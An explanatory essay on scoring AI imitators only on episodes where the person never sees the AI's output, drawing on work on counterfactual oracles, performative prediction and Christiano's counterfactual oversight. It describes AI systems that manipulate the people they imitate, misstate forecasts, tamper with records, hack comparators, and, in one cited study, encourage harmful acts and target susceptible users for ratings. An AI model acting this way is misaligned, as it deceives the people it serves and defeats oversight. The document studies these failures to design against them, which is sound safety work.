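# Scoring an AI's imitation of a person only on episodes the person handles without it

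## Why an imitator can score better by changing the person it imitates

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to do what a person would do in the same situation. Engineers collect examples that pair a situation with the person's response, then adjust the system until its output closely matches those responses. Arbital's *How common is imitation?* observes that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers, though people seldom describe these systems as imitators.

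If a person sees an AI system's output while she works, and engineers score the system on how well it matches her, the system can improve its score either by learning more about her or by making her easier to match. AI safety researchers tend to consider imitation one of the safer ways to train a system, since a good copy of a person should do roughly what the person would have done, but this reasoning assumes that the person doesn't change.

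An imitator is an AI system that learns to reproduce a person's responses, and its imitation loss measures the mismatch between its output and the person's response (lower is better). For example, an imitator might learn to reproduce the decisions of a clerk who approves or refuses applications in a grants office. For each application, the imitator outputs a probability that she will approve, which goes straight to the scoring software, and a one-word draft decision, "approve" or "refuse", which the office can show on her screen.

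A common imitation loss for a task like this is the logarithmic loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what she then did. Its unit is the nat. An imitator that put 0.9 on approval loses 0.105 nats if she approves and 2.303 if she refuses, so confident mistakes are expensive. If she approves with true probability p and the imitator states q, the loss averages

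−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q is zero at q = p, so the imitator does best by stating the true probability. Some loss remains even then:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is the entropy of her decision. The imitator cannot reduce it by forecasting better. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.693 when p is one half.

### What a one-word draft does to the loss

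For example, the clerk might approve a borderline application with probability 0.6 when she works without the draft, which makes the best attainable loss H(0.6), or 0.673 nats. Now the office shows her the draft. Half the time she follows it, and otherwise she decides as she would have without it. An "approve" draft therefore raises the probability of approval to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and a "refuse" draft lowers it to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

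| What the clerk sees | Probability that she approves | Best attainable loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| "Approve" | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| "Refuse" | 0.3 | 0.611 |

Either draft makes the clerk more predictable, and "approve" cuts the loss by about a quarter. An imitator with no information about her that always stated 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693 nats on this application. Perfect knowledge of her unaided habits would lower that by only 0.020 nats, while the "approve" draft lowers the loss by a further 0.173 nats, more than eight times as much.

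The gain grows as she defers more to the drafts. If she followed nine drafts in ten, an "approve" draft would raise her probability of approving to 0.96 and reduce the expected loss to 0.168 nats. If she followed every draft, the loss would be zero. The imitator can gain most on the applications where her own judgement was most open, which are presumably the ones the office employs her for. An application that she would approve 99 times in 100 without a draft has an expected loss of only 0.056 nats, so a draft can't reduce the loss by more than that.

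So far the better-scoring draft has pushed the clerk the way she already leaned, but it can also push her the other way. Suppose she follows "refuse" drafts more readily, nine times in ten, because refusals rarely embarrass her later. Her probability of approving then falls to 0.06 and the best attainable loss to 0.227, well below the 0.500 that an "approve" draft achieves. The imitator now scores best by drafting a refusal for an applicant whom the clerk, on her own, would more often than not have funded.

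### The score is right and the clerk has moved

The draft changes the behaviour that the loss measures, but nothing is falsified. After seeing an "approve" draft, the clerk does approve eight times in ten. The imitator predicts approval with probability 0.8, and the software computes the loss correctly from a true record.

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that affect what they predict. The worry is much older, and *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any economic forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. Franco Modigliani and other later scholars answered that a forecaster can allow for a forecast's effect and still be right, provided that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

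Standard training theory leaves the effect out because it minimises the expected loss over a fixed distribution of data, D. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) compares this with the performative risk, the expected loss over D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the grants office, D is the clerk's behaviour without drafts and D(θ) is her behaviour with them. Minimising the performative risk means choosing θ partly for its effect on the clerk. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows the same structure in a causal diagram, where the features of a case affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction.

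People's reactions to a model can also make it less accurate. In a credit-scoring example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), customers rearrange their finances to game the predictor until it stops working, and the lender can see its accuracy fall. The clerk moves towards the forecast instead, so the change can't be detected from a drop in accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows an extreme case in which prediction rules match the distribution of outcomes exactly but explain none of the variance. If every draft in an office read "refuse" and the clerk signed them all, the imitator would be perfectly accurate even though nobody was choosing between applicants.

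The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best under it by stating what it believes. This holds only if the prediction does not influence the outcome, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If it does, a proper rule creates an incentive to push outcomes towards the extremes, where they are easier to predict, according to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). The paper's worst case is that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

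An imitator can also score better by misstating its forecast if the person sees that forecast. The clerk sees only the draft, so the imitator still does best by stating the true probability. Suppose the office showed her the stated probability q instead, and she approved with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. The only accurate forecast would then be 0.6, with a loss of 0.673. Stating 0.82 would raise her probability of approving to 0.71 and reduce the loss to 0.638, even though the forecast would be eleven points too high. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations in a toy setting and found that errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common. They also proved that, for two outcomes and bounded influence, scoring rules can be designed to make the best report arbitrarily close to an accurate forecast. With more than two outcomes this is impossible. Even where such rules exist, they wouldn't solve the clerk's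 problem, because a forecast of 0.8 is already accurate once she has seen the draft.

Tampering with a reward signal is a different failure from changing the person. An imitator with write access to the office's records could let the clerk refuse and then change the entry to "approve". Its loss would fall without any change in the clerk, and anyone who compared the entry with her signed letter would catch the tampering. In the office with the drafts, the same audit would find every entry correct. Locking the records would prevent tampering but wouldn't stop the drafts from influencing the clerk. People use "reward hacking" for both failures, and for other things. In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda by Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI, one reader reserved the phrase mainly for cases like sensor tampering, while Gleave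 applied it to exploiting the learned model that supplies the reward.

### Which kinds of training reward influence

Gleave's agenda rates training approaches by how much incentive they give a system to exploit the helper models that train or check it. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward model "high" and imitation learning "low", in a table it calls subjective. Imitation gets the low rating because it only pressures a system to match a set of demonstrations, so the nearest thing to reward hacking is overfitting. But a system that learns from a human overseer's feedback may learn to trick the overseer.

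Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in the comments. He imagined an agent that acts in the world while learning to imitate. It could imitate less accurately for a while, use that time to install surveillance of the humans around it or make them easier to predict, and then imitate them more accurately afterward. He added that he probably agreed that imitation is less risky than the alternatives.

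Gleave's reply, listed on LessWrong under *All of AdamGleave's Comments + Replies*, depends on where the human responses come from. In behavioural cloning, engineers train the system on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. Suppose the grants office trains its imitator on last year's decisions. Nothing the imitator does to the clerk next year changes those decisions or the loss on them. Installing the cameras would even count against the imitator, because the people in the recordings didn't do that.

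Gleave granted that a different set-up would reward what Filan described. If the engineers use reinforcement learning and reward the system for doing what a human labeller chooses in the same state, the labeller chooses while the system is running, and the system may already have influenced that choice. He thought the strategy would be hard to find by trial and error, though a system with situational awareness (knowledge of its own training and circumstances) quite probably could find it. Using the clerk's draft this way is much easier to discover than using Filan's cameras, because the draft is part of the imitator's ordinary output and influences the very decision that the software is about to score, so the imitator doesn't have to sacrifice anything early on.

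Many real systems fall between training on a fixed archive and training on a live reward. An office might retrain its imitator of a clerk every quarter on the latest logs. Each round uses a fixed dataset, but the logs include decisions that the imitator's earlier drafts influenced, which makes those decisions easier to predict. Whether the imitator learns to exploit this depends on whether training credits a draft for its effect on the clerk, which plain cloning of the logs never does.

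Even if training doesn't reward a system for changing people, the finished system might still try to. Gleave made an exception for a system with an inner objective (a goal that training happened to produce) of matching what humans do at the moment it acts. Such a system would have a reason to change them whatever dataset it was trained on. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes two related possibilities. A model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score, or it might learn only from historical data and then generalise badly once it has information showing that it can influence the outcome.

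There is some experimental evidence that a model trained on live responses learns to score better by influencing the person who gives them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues collected a small language model's conversations with simulated users, trained the model towards the conversations that users rated best and away from the worst, and repeated the cycle. In one environment, a user asks for advice about a harmful step, acts on the advice or doesn't, and then rates the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the harmful step when doing so led to better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, models learned to identify them and to behave properly with everyone else. The users were themselves language models, and the reward was for approval, whereas an imitator is rewarded for agreement.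 The experiment is relevant to the clerk only because both rewards depend on a response that the system can change.

Williams and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with continued safety training and a second model that filtered out bad conversations. Both helped in some environments but made things worse in others, which is a reason to look at the incentive itself. Commercial recommender systems are a similar case. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

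Some of this influence is welcome. A draft that reminds the clerk of an eligibility rule may improve her decisions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) builds tests to detect learners that improve their scores by shifting their own data, but it states that the goal is not to prevent changes of mind that come from good arguments or evidence. The imitation loss, however, is the same whether the clerk learned something or just gave way, so a live score rewards both.

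One proposed remedy is to pick some episodes at random after the imitator has committed its draft, and to hide the draft from the clerk in those episodes. The office then scores the imitator only on those episodes, where its draft could not have influenced her decision.

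## How the scoring rule works, from oracle to imitator

Researchers first worked out this remedy for oracles. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It ought to be easier to control than a system that acts in the world directly, but people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the oracle receives its reward for a correct prediction.

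Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for a design that would be safe even in the worst case. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get its users to release it from confinement, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off after every answer and letting nobody read what it wrote would remove any gain from manipulating people, but also any gain from being right. So they proposed hiding only a few answers, at random, and rewarding the oracle only for those. They called the design a counterfactual oracle because it chooses each answer as if nobody were going to read it.

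### The oracle's reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the random event that hides an answer an erasure, E. The indicator I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

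If there is no erasure, the users give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it until F is known, then gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o). Everitt and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a biased coin that switches the oracle between "read mode", where the reward is always zero, and "reward mode", where nobody reads the answer and a machine gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

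To see which answer earns most, take the common rule S = −(F − o)² and write m for the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then

−P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²].

Nobody reads o when an erasure happens, so m and the variance don't depend on o, as they would if people read it. The oracle can therefore affect only the last term, which is zero when o = m. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, the best answer is o = E(F | E), where the first E stands for expectation and the second for the erasure. The probability of an erasure multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether erasures are rare or common.

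The design limits what people can usefully ask, because the answers they read are only as good as the scoring of the unread ones. For example, "Will this medical treatment work?" gets an informative answer only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the scoring system gets the result.

### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its only input was which company the question was about. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the public saw it, the forecast partly confirmed itself:

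profit when read = 0.7 × profit when unread + 0.6 × forecast.

The network learned only from erasures, and its squared error fell to zero in those cases but not on the forecasts that the public read.

For a company that earns 6 when nobody sees the forecast, the trained network correctly forecasts 6. But if the public reads that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. Every published forecast misses by 30 per cent of what the company would have earned had nobody seen it. If the 26 companies come up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19, and further training won't reduce it.

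The only forecast for this company that would come true after publication is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o. An oracle rewarded on its published forecasts would therefore do best by announcing 10.5, and the company would earn 75% more than it would have without the forecast. The oracle could reach 10.5 without planning to. If it forecast 6 and the company earned 7.8, it might forecast 7.8 next time. The company would then earn 8.88, then 9.53 after the next correction, and so on up to 10.5.

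This example has a single self-confirming answer, but many questions have several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. An answer of 0.1 would be correct because it would keep investors away, but 0.9 would also be correct because it would attract them. If the oracle has to give a self-confirming answer, its choice between the two affects whether she succeeds. A counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because there is only one expected value given an erasure.

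Heitzig nevertheless objects to the counterfactual question because anyone who reads the answer is, by reading it, outside the world it describes. The experiment supports his objection, since every published forecast was wrong except the one for the company with no profit. This is a serious defect for an investor, but I think it matters much less in the grants office, which wants the imitator to reproduce the clerk's own judgement.

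The counterfactual question is about what she decides without a draft. A forecast of what she does after reading one is partly a forecast of how the draft affects her.

### The same rule in the grants office

According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), this type of solution should also work for incentive problems in many other contexts. For imitation, the clerk's decision replaces the share price. An erasure, as the oracle literature calls it, becomes an unaided episode, in which she decides without seeing the imitator's output. In an assisted episode, the office uses the output. Each application then goes through five steps.

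1. The application arrives, and the office's software passes it to the imitator.
2. The imitator commits its probability of approval, q, and its one-word draft. The software seals both, so that nobody can read or change them.
3. The software makes the selection draw. With probability ε, the unaided share, the episode is unaided. Otherwise it is assisted.
4. In an unaided episode, the clerk reads the application and decides with no draft on her screen. The comparator, an automatic procedure, then opens the sealed output and computes the imitation loss, and the training software adjusts the imitator. Nobody ever sees the draft.
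5. In an assisted episode, the office opens the draft and either shows it to the clerk or sends it out as the decision. The comparator computes nothing, and the imitator learns nothing from what happens next.

The draw has to come after the imitator has committed its output, because an imitator that knew the result beforehand could forecast carefully in the unaided episodes and manipulate the clerk in the others.

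Let U be 1 in an unaided episode and 0 in an assisted one, and let y be 1 if the clerk approves and 0 if she refuses. With the logarithmic loss, the loss for one episode is

L = U · [−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)].

If p₀ is the probability that she approves without a draft, the loss averages

ε · [−p₀ ln q − (1 − p₀) ln(1 − q)].

The draft does not appear in this expression. For the borderline application, p₀ is 0.6, so the imitator scores best by stating 0.6, regardless of the draft. The table compares this with live scoring, where the clerk sees every draft and every decision is scored.

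| Draft | Best q, live scoring | Loss, live scoring | Best q, unaided only | Loss per unaided episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| "Refuse" | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| "Refuse", if she follows such drafts nine times in ten | 0.06 | 0.227 | 0.6 | 0.673 |

An imitator that kept stating its old probabilities under the new scheme would be penalized. If it stated 0.8, which was accurate when she had an "approve" draft in front of her, its average loss in unaided episodes would be 0.778. If it stated 0.06, the loss would be 1.713. The imitator can now improve within an episode only by knowing more about how she decides on her own.

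The draft doesn't affect the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which word the imitator writes. This is a gap in the design because, with ε at 0.05, the office would still use the draft in nineteen episodes out of twenty, and an arbitrary word could influence the clerk as much as a calculated one. The simplest fix is for the software to write the draft by a fixed rule, "approve" whenever q is above one half.

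Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another fix, for questions where the oracle must name the most likely outcome and give its probability o. One version of their rule gives a score of 2o − o² if the named outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. For the borderline application, "approve" with probability 0.6 scores 0.36 on average and "refuse" with probability 0.4 scores only 0.16, so the highest-scoring draft is the decision the clerk is more likely to make. The logarithmic loss alone doesn't favor either report, because both express the same forecast.

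Step 5 also departs slightly from Armstrong and O'Rourke's original design, in which the oracle receives a reward of zero when people read its answer. The imitator instead gets no training update. The two rules are equivalent on average, since a constant doesn't change which q is best. But zero is also the logarithmic loss of a perfect forecast. Under the zero-reward rule, an imitator that learned by trial and error would receive a perfect score nineteen times in twenty regardless of what it wrote, and would therefore learn slowly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter separation, in which a predictor trains on a fixed dataset and its deployed outputs never feed back into training.

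An episode can also cover more than one application. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a single erasure cover several questions and add up the scores. The office could likewise make one draw for a whole morning's files, which would help if a draft on one file tends to influence how the clerk sees the next.

### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, arrived at nearly the same procedure while working on a different problem, the burden of supervision. *Human in counterfactual loop* is about autonomous systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. A person can direct every action of such a system, watch it and override it when necessary, or leave it alone. Christiano adds a fourth option, in which the system has a very small probability of consulting a person before each action but always does what it predicts the person would say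 if consulted.

His example probability is 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, so a system that made a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times a day. As long as the system can't predict the draw, it must predict what the person will say given that the draw selects this decision. This is E(F | E) again, with a person's instruction in place of a share price.

Rare consultation saves money and lets the overseer think for longer. She can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and her answer can arrive long after the machine has acted. Likewise, if the grants clerk normally has ten minutes for each file, the office could give her an hour for each unaided one, and the imitator would learn to predict her more careful decisions.

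Christiano gives two reasons not to cut the probability to zero. First, an overseer whom the system consulted once a century might forget what her job was, though he considers this a weak constraint because one person can cover thousands of machines. Second, the system needs examples to learn from. A sophisticated AI might need very few, since anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what she will think of a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult her regularly. His figure wouldn't suit a single clerk, because in an office with 20,000 applications a year she would handle one unaided only about once every five years.

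Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, recommended $50,000 for Christiano's project on the idea. In the project summary, Christiano wrote that the system might do harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and that the operator might have to oversee work too complex for her to judge unaided. The scoring rule doesn't help with the second problem. If the clerk can't follow a complicated budget, an accurate imitator will approve the same bad budgets she would.

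Christiano later described the proposal in ordinary machine learning terms. After engineers deploy a system, the cases it handles become less like its training examples. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a system that keeps learning from a random sample of its live cases. The sample is drawn after the system has acted, so that the cases it trains on don't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano thought this was overkill for most purposes, and he doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator to pick the cases.

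He doesn't present the draw in either piece as protection against an AI that manipulates its overseer, and one version of his proposal wouldn't provide it. In that version, he describes the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly, while the evaluator rates a few random cases. But the clerk has to read a draft to rate it, so the draft can influence her rating. Random selection alone doesn't prevent this, so the office also has to keep the draft from her in the episodes used for scoring.

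### Dai's identification of the two ideas

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) pointed out that Christiano's counterfactual oversight is the counterfactual oracle applied to human imitation. In Dai's terms, an erasure means the software has picked the current episode for training.

Dai breaks the design into familiar parts. An automatic system trains the oracle by measuring the distance between its output and a label. Nothing the oracle outputs can affect how people produce the label. The oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when conditions change, and its training episodes are selected at random. Most supervised learning assumes that the labels are independent of the model's output, but this assumption fails in an office that shows the clerk every draft.

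One reader couldn't find any human imitation in the piece by Christiano that Dai had linked. Dai replied that it was in the earlier piece, where the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do. Predicting what a person would say is the same as imitating her, and this imitation oversees the system by giving it instructions.

Imitation also makes it easier to write questions for the oracle. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. His example was how to choose among a million AI safety projects. For this question to have a measurable answer, the funders would have to commit that, if an erasure occurred, they would fund two random teams for a year and compare the results. Dai's entries avoid this by asking what people would write or recommend.

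In one entry, the oracle predicts the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, over some future period in which nobody has seen the prediction. Its reward depends on how closely the predicted posts resemble those readers rank highest. Users would get roughly the research they would have written themselves, only sooner. Dai commented that the entry was close to Christiano's proposal and to imitation learning.

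In another entry, the oracle predicts which actions a committee would recommend next, and the system then carries them out. The committee may recommend further queries, such as what would happen if the next action were X. If an erasure occurs on that query, someone does X and the committee records the consequences. Carrying out the predicted actions goes further than showing the clerk a draft on a screen. It corresponds to an assisted episode in which the office sends out the imitator's decision without showing it to her.

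The forum entry also makes the comparator much harder to build. Checking "approve" against "refuse" takes one line of code, but judging whether two research posts are similar may take another machine-learning model. Dai acknowledged that the oracle might produce output that attacks such a model, and suggested falling back on a simpler measure if the model isn't secure.

### What the person may see

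Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, thought at first that a counterfactual oracle couldn't imitate people. In a 2019 exchange with Dai, he argued that it could only handle questions a machine can check. He reasoned that if people saw the question in a scored episode, the oracle would have an incentive to trick them into building an unsafe AI that would take over and make the oracle's answer come true.

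Dai answered that people may see the question as long as they don't see the oracle's answer. They work out their own answer, and an automatic system compares it with the oracle's. Cohen accepted the point but was still uneasy about relying on a similarity measure, which he considered complicated even in theory.

That distinction gives "uninfluenced" a precise meaning. The clerk's decision in an episode is uninfluenced if its probabilities would be the same whatever output the imitator had committed for that episode. With x for the application,

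P(y | x, output, unaided) = P(y | x, unaided).

She may read the whole file, look up the rules, take as long as she likes, and even know that the imitator has already committed to a guess about her. But nothing that depends on the content of that guess may reach her before she decides. A supervisor who has glimpsed the guess breaks this condition by mentioning the case to her. A queue that puts predicted approvals at the top also breaks it, because a file's position would reveal the guess.

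A blank space where the draft usually appears doesn't break the condition. She can tell from the blank that the episode is unaided, which may make her more careful, but it looks the same whichever word the imitator wrote. The condition covers only the output for the current episode. Drafts she read last week may well have changed how she reads today's file.

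## The argument that influence no longer pays

Hiding the current draft from the clerk is one of six conditions that have to hold before an imitator stops gaining from influence over her. As the premises of an argument, they are:

1. Only losses from unaided episodes shape the imitator.
2. In an unaided episode, the imitator's output reaches the comparator and nobody else.
3. The comparator measures the real mismatch between the output and the person's response.
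4. The person's unaided response doesn't depend on any output of this imitator or a similar system.
5. The imitator has an episode-only objective, which means it cares about the loss in the current episode and nothing later.
6. The imitator can't predict the selection draw.

If all six are true, no output can lower the loss by affecting the person.

The proof is short. Write a for the imitator's whole output, x for the application, y for the clerk's decision and C(a, y) for the number that the comparator produces. When the imitator commits a, the average loss for the episode is

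P(unaided | a) · Σ P(y | x, a, unaided) · C(a, y),

where the sum runs over "approve" and "refuse". Assisted episodes add nothing to it and later episodes don't count, so the imitator can gain only by making this expression smaller. Its output appears in all three factors. The first factor is ε for every output, because the imitator commits before the draw and can't predict it. The second is just the clerk's own habit, P(y | x, unaided), because neither this output nor any other has altered it. That leaves the third, and if the comparator measures the real mismatch, the only way to lower it is to match her habit more closely.

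| If this premise fails | Then in the grants office |
|---|---|
| Only unaided losses count | An engineer retrains the imitator on the full decision log, and an "approve" draft on the borderline application again cuts the loss from 0.673 to 0.500 nats. |
| Only the comparator gets the output | An automatic email tells the clerk that the imitator expects an approval. She leans towards approving, and the office scores her decision as unaided. |
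| The comparator measures the real mismatch | A bug gives a loss of zero to any output with a stray symbol in it. The imitator learns to add the symbol and stops forecasting her. |
| Her unaided response depends on no AI output | A second imitator shows her its draft while the first one's stays sealed, so each can profit from decisions that the other has made predictable. |
| The objective is episode-only | The imitator drafts refusals for a month, until she refuses nearly everything even without a draft. After that she is easy to forecast. |
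| The imitator can't predict the draw | The imitator forecasts accurately when it expects an unaided episode. Its other drafts can say anything, at no cost to its score. |

A month of refusals helps the imitator only if the drafts have a lasting effect on the clerk. If she forgot every draft overnight, even an imitator that planned across episodes would gain nothing from them. An imitator that could predict the draw but cared only about the current episode also couldn't lower its loss by influencing her. But the loss would no longer constrain the drafts she reads, because she reads them only in assisted episodes, which aren't scored.

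### The arrow that the design cuts

A causal influence diagram shows the same argument. It has a node for the system's decision, a node for its score and nodes for whatever lies between, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can gain from controlling a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the score. When the office scores every decision live, one such chain runs from the draft through the clerk's decision to the loss.

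*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) shows that a system can't gain from changing a variable that has no path to its score, and can't influence a variable that its decision has no path to. Under the scoring rule, the draft reaches the clerk only in assisted episodes, and her decision affects the loss only in unaided ones, so no episode has a path from the draft through her decision to the loss.

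If no path in the diagram runs from the imitator's decision through a variable to the score, the imitator can't gain by controlling that variable, whatever numbers are used. The office therefore doesn't have to measure how suggestible the clerk is. If there is such a path, a gain is possible but not guaranteed. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves only that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram makes controlling the variable worthwhile. A clerk who ignored every draft, for example, would give the imitator nothing to exploit even under live scoring.

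*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* puts both situations in one drawing, a twin network. It contains the actual world, where people read the answer, and a counterfactual world where nobody does, and only the counterfactual world affects the reward. For the clerk, the two chains are:

- draft → her decision after reading it
- her decision without a draft → loss

The application and her habits affect both the decision she makes after reading the draft and the one she makes without it. The sealed probability also has an arrow to the loss, because the comparator takes it as input. Live scoring would add an arrow to the loss from her decision after reading the draft. The design removes that arrow and keeps the one from the sealed probability, so accuracy still lowers the loss. Nobody can observe both decisions on the same application, but the selection draw gives the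 office a random sample of the decisions she makes without a draft.

Drafts can still sway the clerk in assisted episodes. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By this definition, an imitator whose draft sways her causes the result without intending it. An applicant can lose a grant as a result, but the score doesn't push the imitator to make its drafts more persuasive.

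The twin network makes the design look slightly safer than it is, because it shows no incentive to influence the clerk's actual decision. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a scored episode cuts only the arrow from the answer to the world and keeps the arrow from the world to the reward. The system still has the incentive but no way to act on it, so an imitator that found a way around the seal in an unaided episode would gain by using it.

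### Sealing the output

The imitator's output has to stay sealed even after the clerk has decided, and the loss can reveal it. If she approves an application and later reads that the loss was 2.303 nats, she can work out that the imitator had given approval a probability of 0.1. She may then wonder what she missed and be warier of the next application like it. The office should therefore keep individual losses from her and report only averages over many episodes.

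If the draft occasionally leaks to the clerk, the imitator regains only a small incentive to influence her. Suppose it leaks in one unaided episode out of ten, the imitator can't tell which, and she follows it half the time, as before. An "approve" draft then raises her average probability of approving the borderline application from 0.60 to 0.62, and the best attainable loss falls from 0.673 to 0.664. This gain of 0.009 nats is about a twentieth of the gain from the same draft under live scoring, and it shrinks at least as fast as the leak rate.

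A flaw in the comparator could be much worse, because a single exploit might bring the loss to zero in every scored episode.

### The security of the comparator

Dai's post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, originally argued that reward hacking and self-confirming predictions can't happen if only an automatic system sees the output in a scored episode, and if that system is secure because it just computes a simple distance. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the system's security was a large assumption, because a physical system computes the loss and that system isn't causally independent of the oracle's predictions. In his view, making the grading system hard to hack has the same problem as "boxing" (confining an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel),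 because people are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

Everitt and colleagues mention a real example of the kind of failure Turner feared. The right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code. They use it to warn that a causal diagram may be only an approximation, and that a system may find a route its designers didn't draw.

Dai replied that his precautions would leave little to attack. The software would only hold the output in a memory buffer, with minimal processing, until the comparator measured its distance from the label. He acknowledged that an oracle might hack even this, but asked whether the risk wasn't much smaller than under reinforcement learning, or when people produce the labels after seeing the output.

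In the grants office, the comparator reads only one number, q, from the imitator. If its programmers forgot to check that q lies between 0 and 1, an output of 1.5 would produce a loss of −0.405 nats whenever she approved, which is better than a perfect forecast would score. One line of code could fix this. Once the software accepts only numbers in that range, an attacker has very little to exploit.

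Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a neural network, wouldn't optimize for hacking the grading system. This is because the training software uses the loss formula to calculate how a small change in q would affect the loss, holding the clerk's decision fixed, so the calculation leaves out any effect of the output on the comparator's memory. Christiano therefore thought the danger belonged under inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to have the objective its designers intended. He conceded that an oracle that hacked its way to zero loss would stop receiving updates, but said so would one that tampered with training in any other way or copied itself elsewhere.

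Dai then distinguished between a system that minimizes the actual distance between its output and the label and one that minimizes the number the grading system computes. The two behave identically in every training episode where no hacking occurs, so engineers can't use the loss to tell them apart and would need another technique, such as examining the system's internals.

At first Dai thought that a system minimizing the actual distance would fully answer Turner. He then noticed that it could also reduce the actual distance by changing the label. For the clerk, this makes three possible objectives:

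| What the imitator minimizes | If it can't get around the seal | If it can overwrite the comparator's result | If it can reach the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mismatch, treating her decision as fixed | Forecasts her | Forecasts her | Forecasts her |
| The mismatch, by any means | Forecasts her | Forecasts her | Makes her predictable |
| The comparator's number | Forecasts her | Overwrites the number | Makes her predictable |

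The office needs an imitator that treats her decision as fixed even when it could influence her. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and thought getting training to produce one was harder than he had realized. He added a note to his original claim saying he had changed his mind.

Turner's objection matters more for some imitators than for others. If an imitator outputs one probability and learns by gradient descent, Dai's precautions are probably enough. They are much weaker against a system that can find and exploit faults in the computer it runs on. The office would then be relying on whatever objective training happened to produce, and it couldn't tell from a low loss what that objective was.

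### Simple and learned comparators

Dai's defence depends on a simple metric, which works for a probability but is a poor measure for free text. Suppose the clerk also writes a letter to each applicant, and the imitator has to draft it. She writes, "We cannot fund this project because the budget is incomplete." One sealed draft reads, "We can fund this project because the budget is complete." Another reads, "Your application is refused because some costs are missing." A comparator that counts word changes, additions and deletions puts the first draft two edits from her letter and the second nine, even though the first reverses her decision and the second gives both her decision and her reason.

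A machine-learning model trained to judge whether two letters mean the same thing would probably rank these drafts correctly, but it would be open to the kind of attack Dai acknowledged for his forum entry. Over thousands of episodes, training could push the imitator's letters towards whatever the judge overrates, perhaps length or a confident tone. The clerk's unaided decisions would stay uninfluenced. The harm would come in assisted episodes, when the office showed her these letters, since the features that raised their scores might sway her too.

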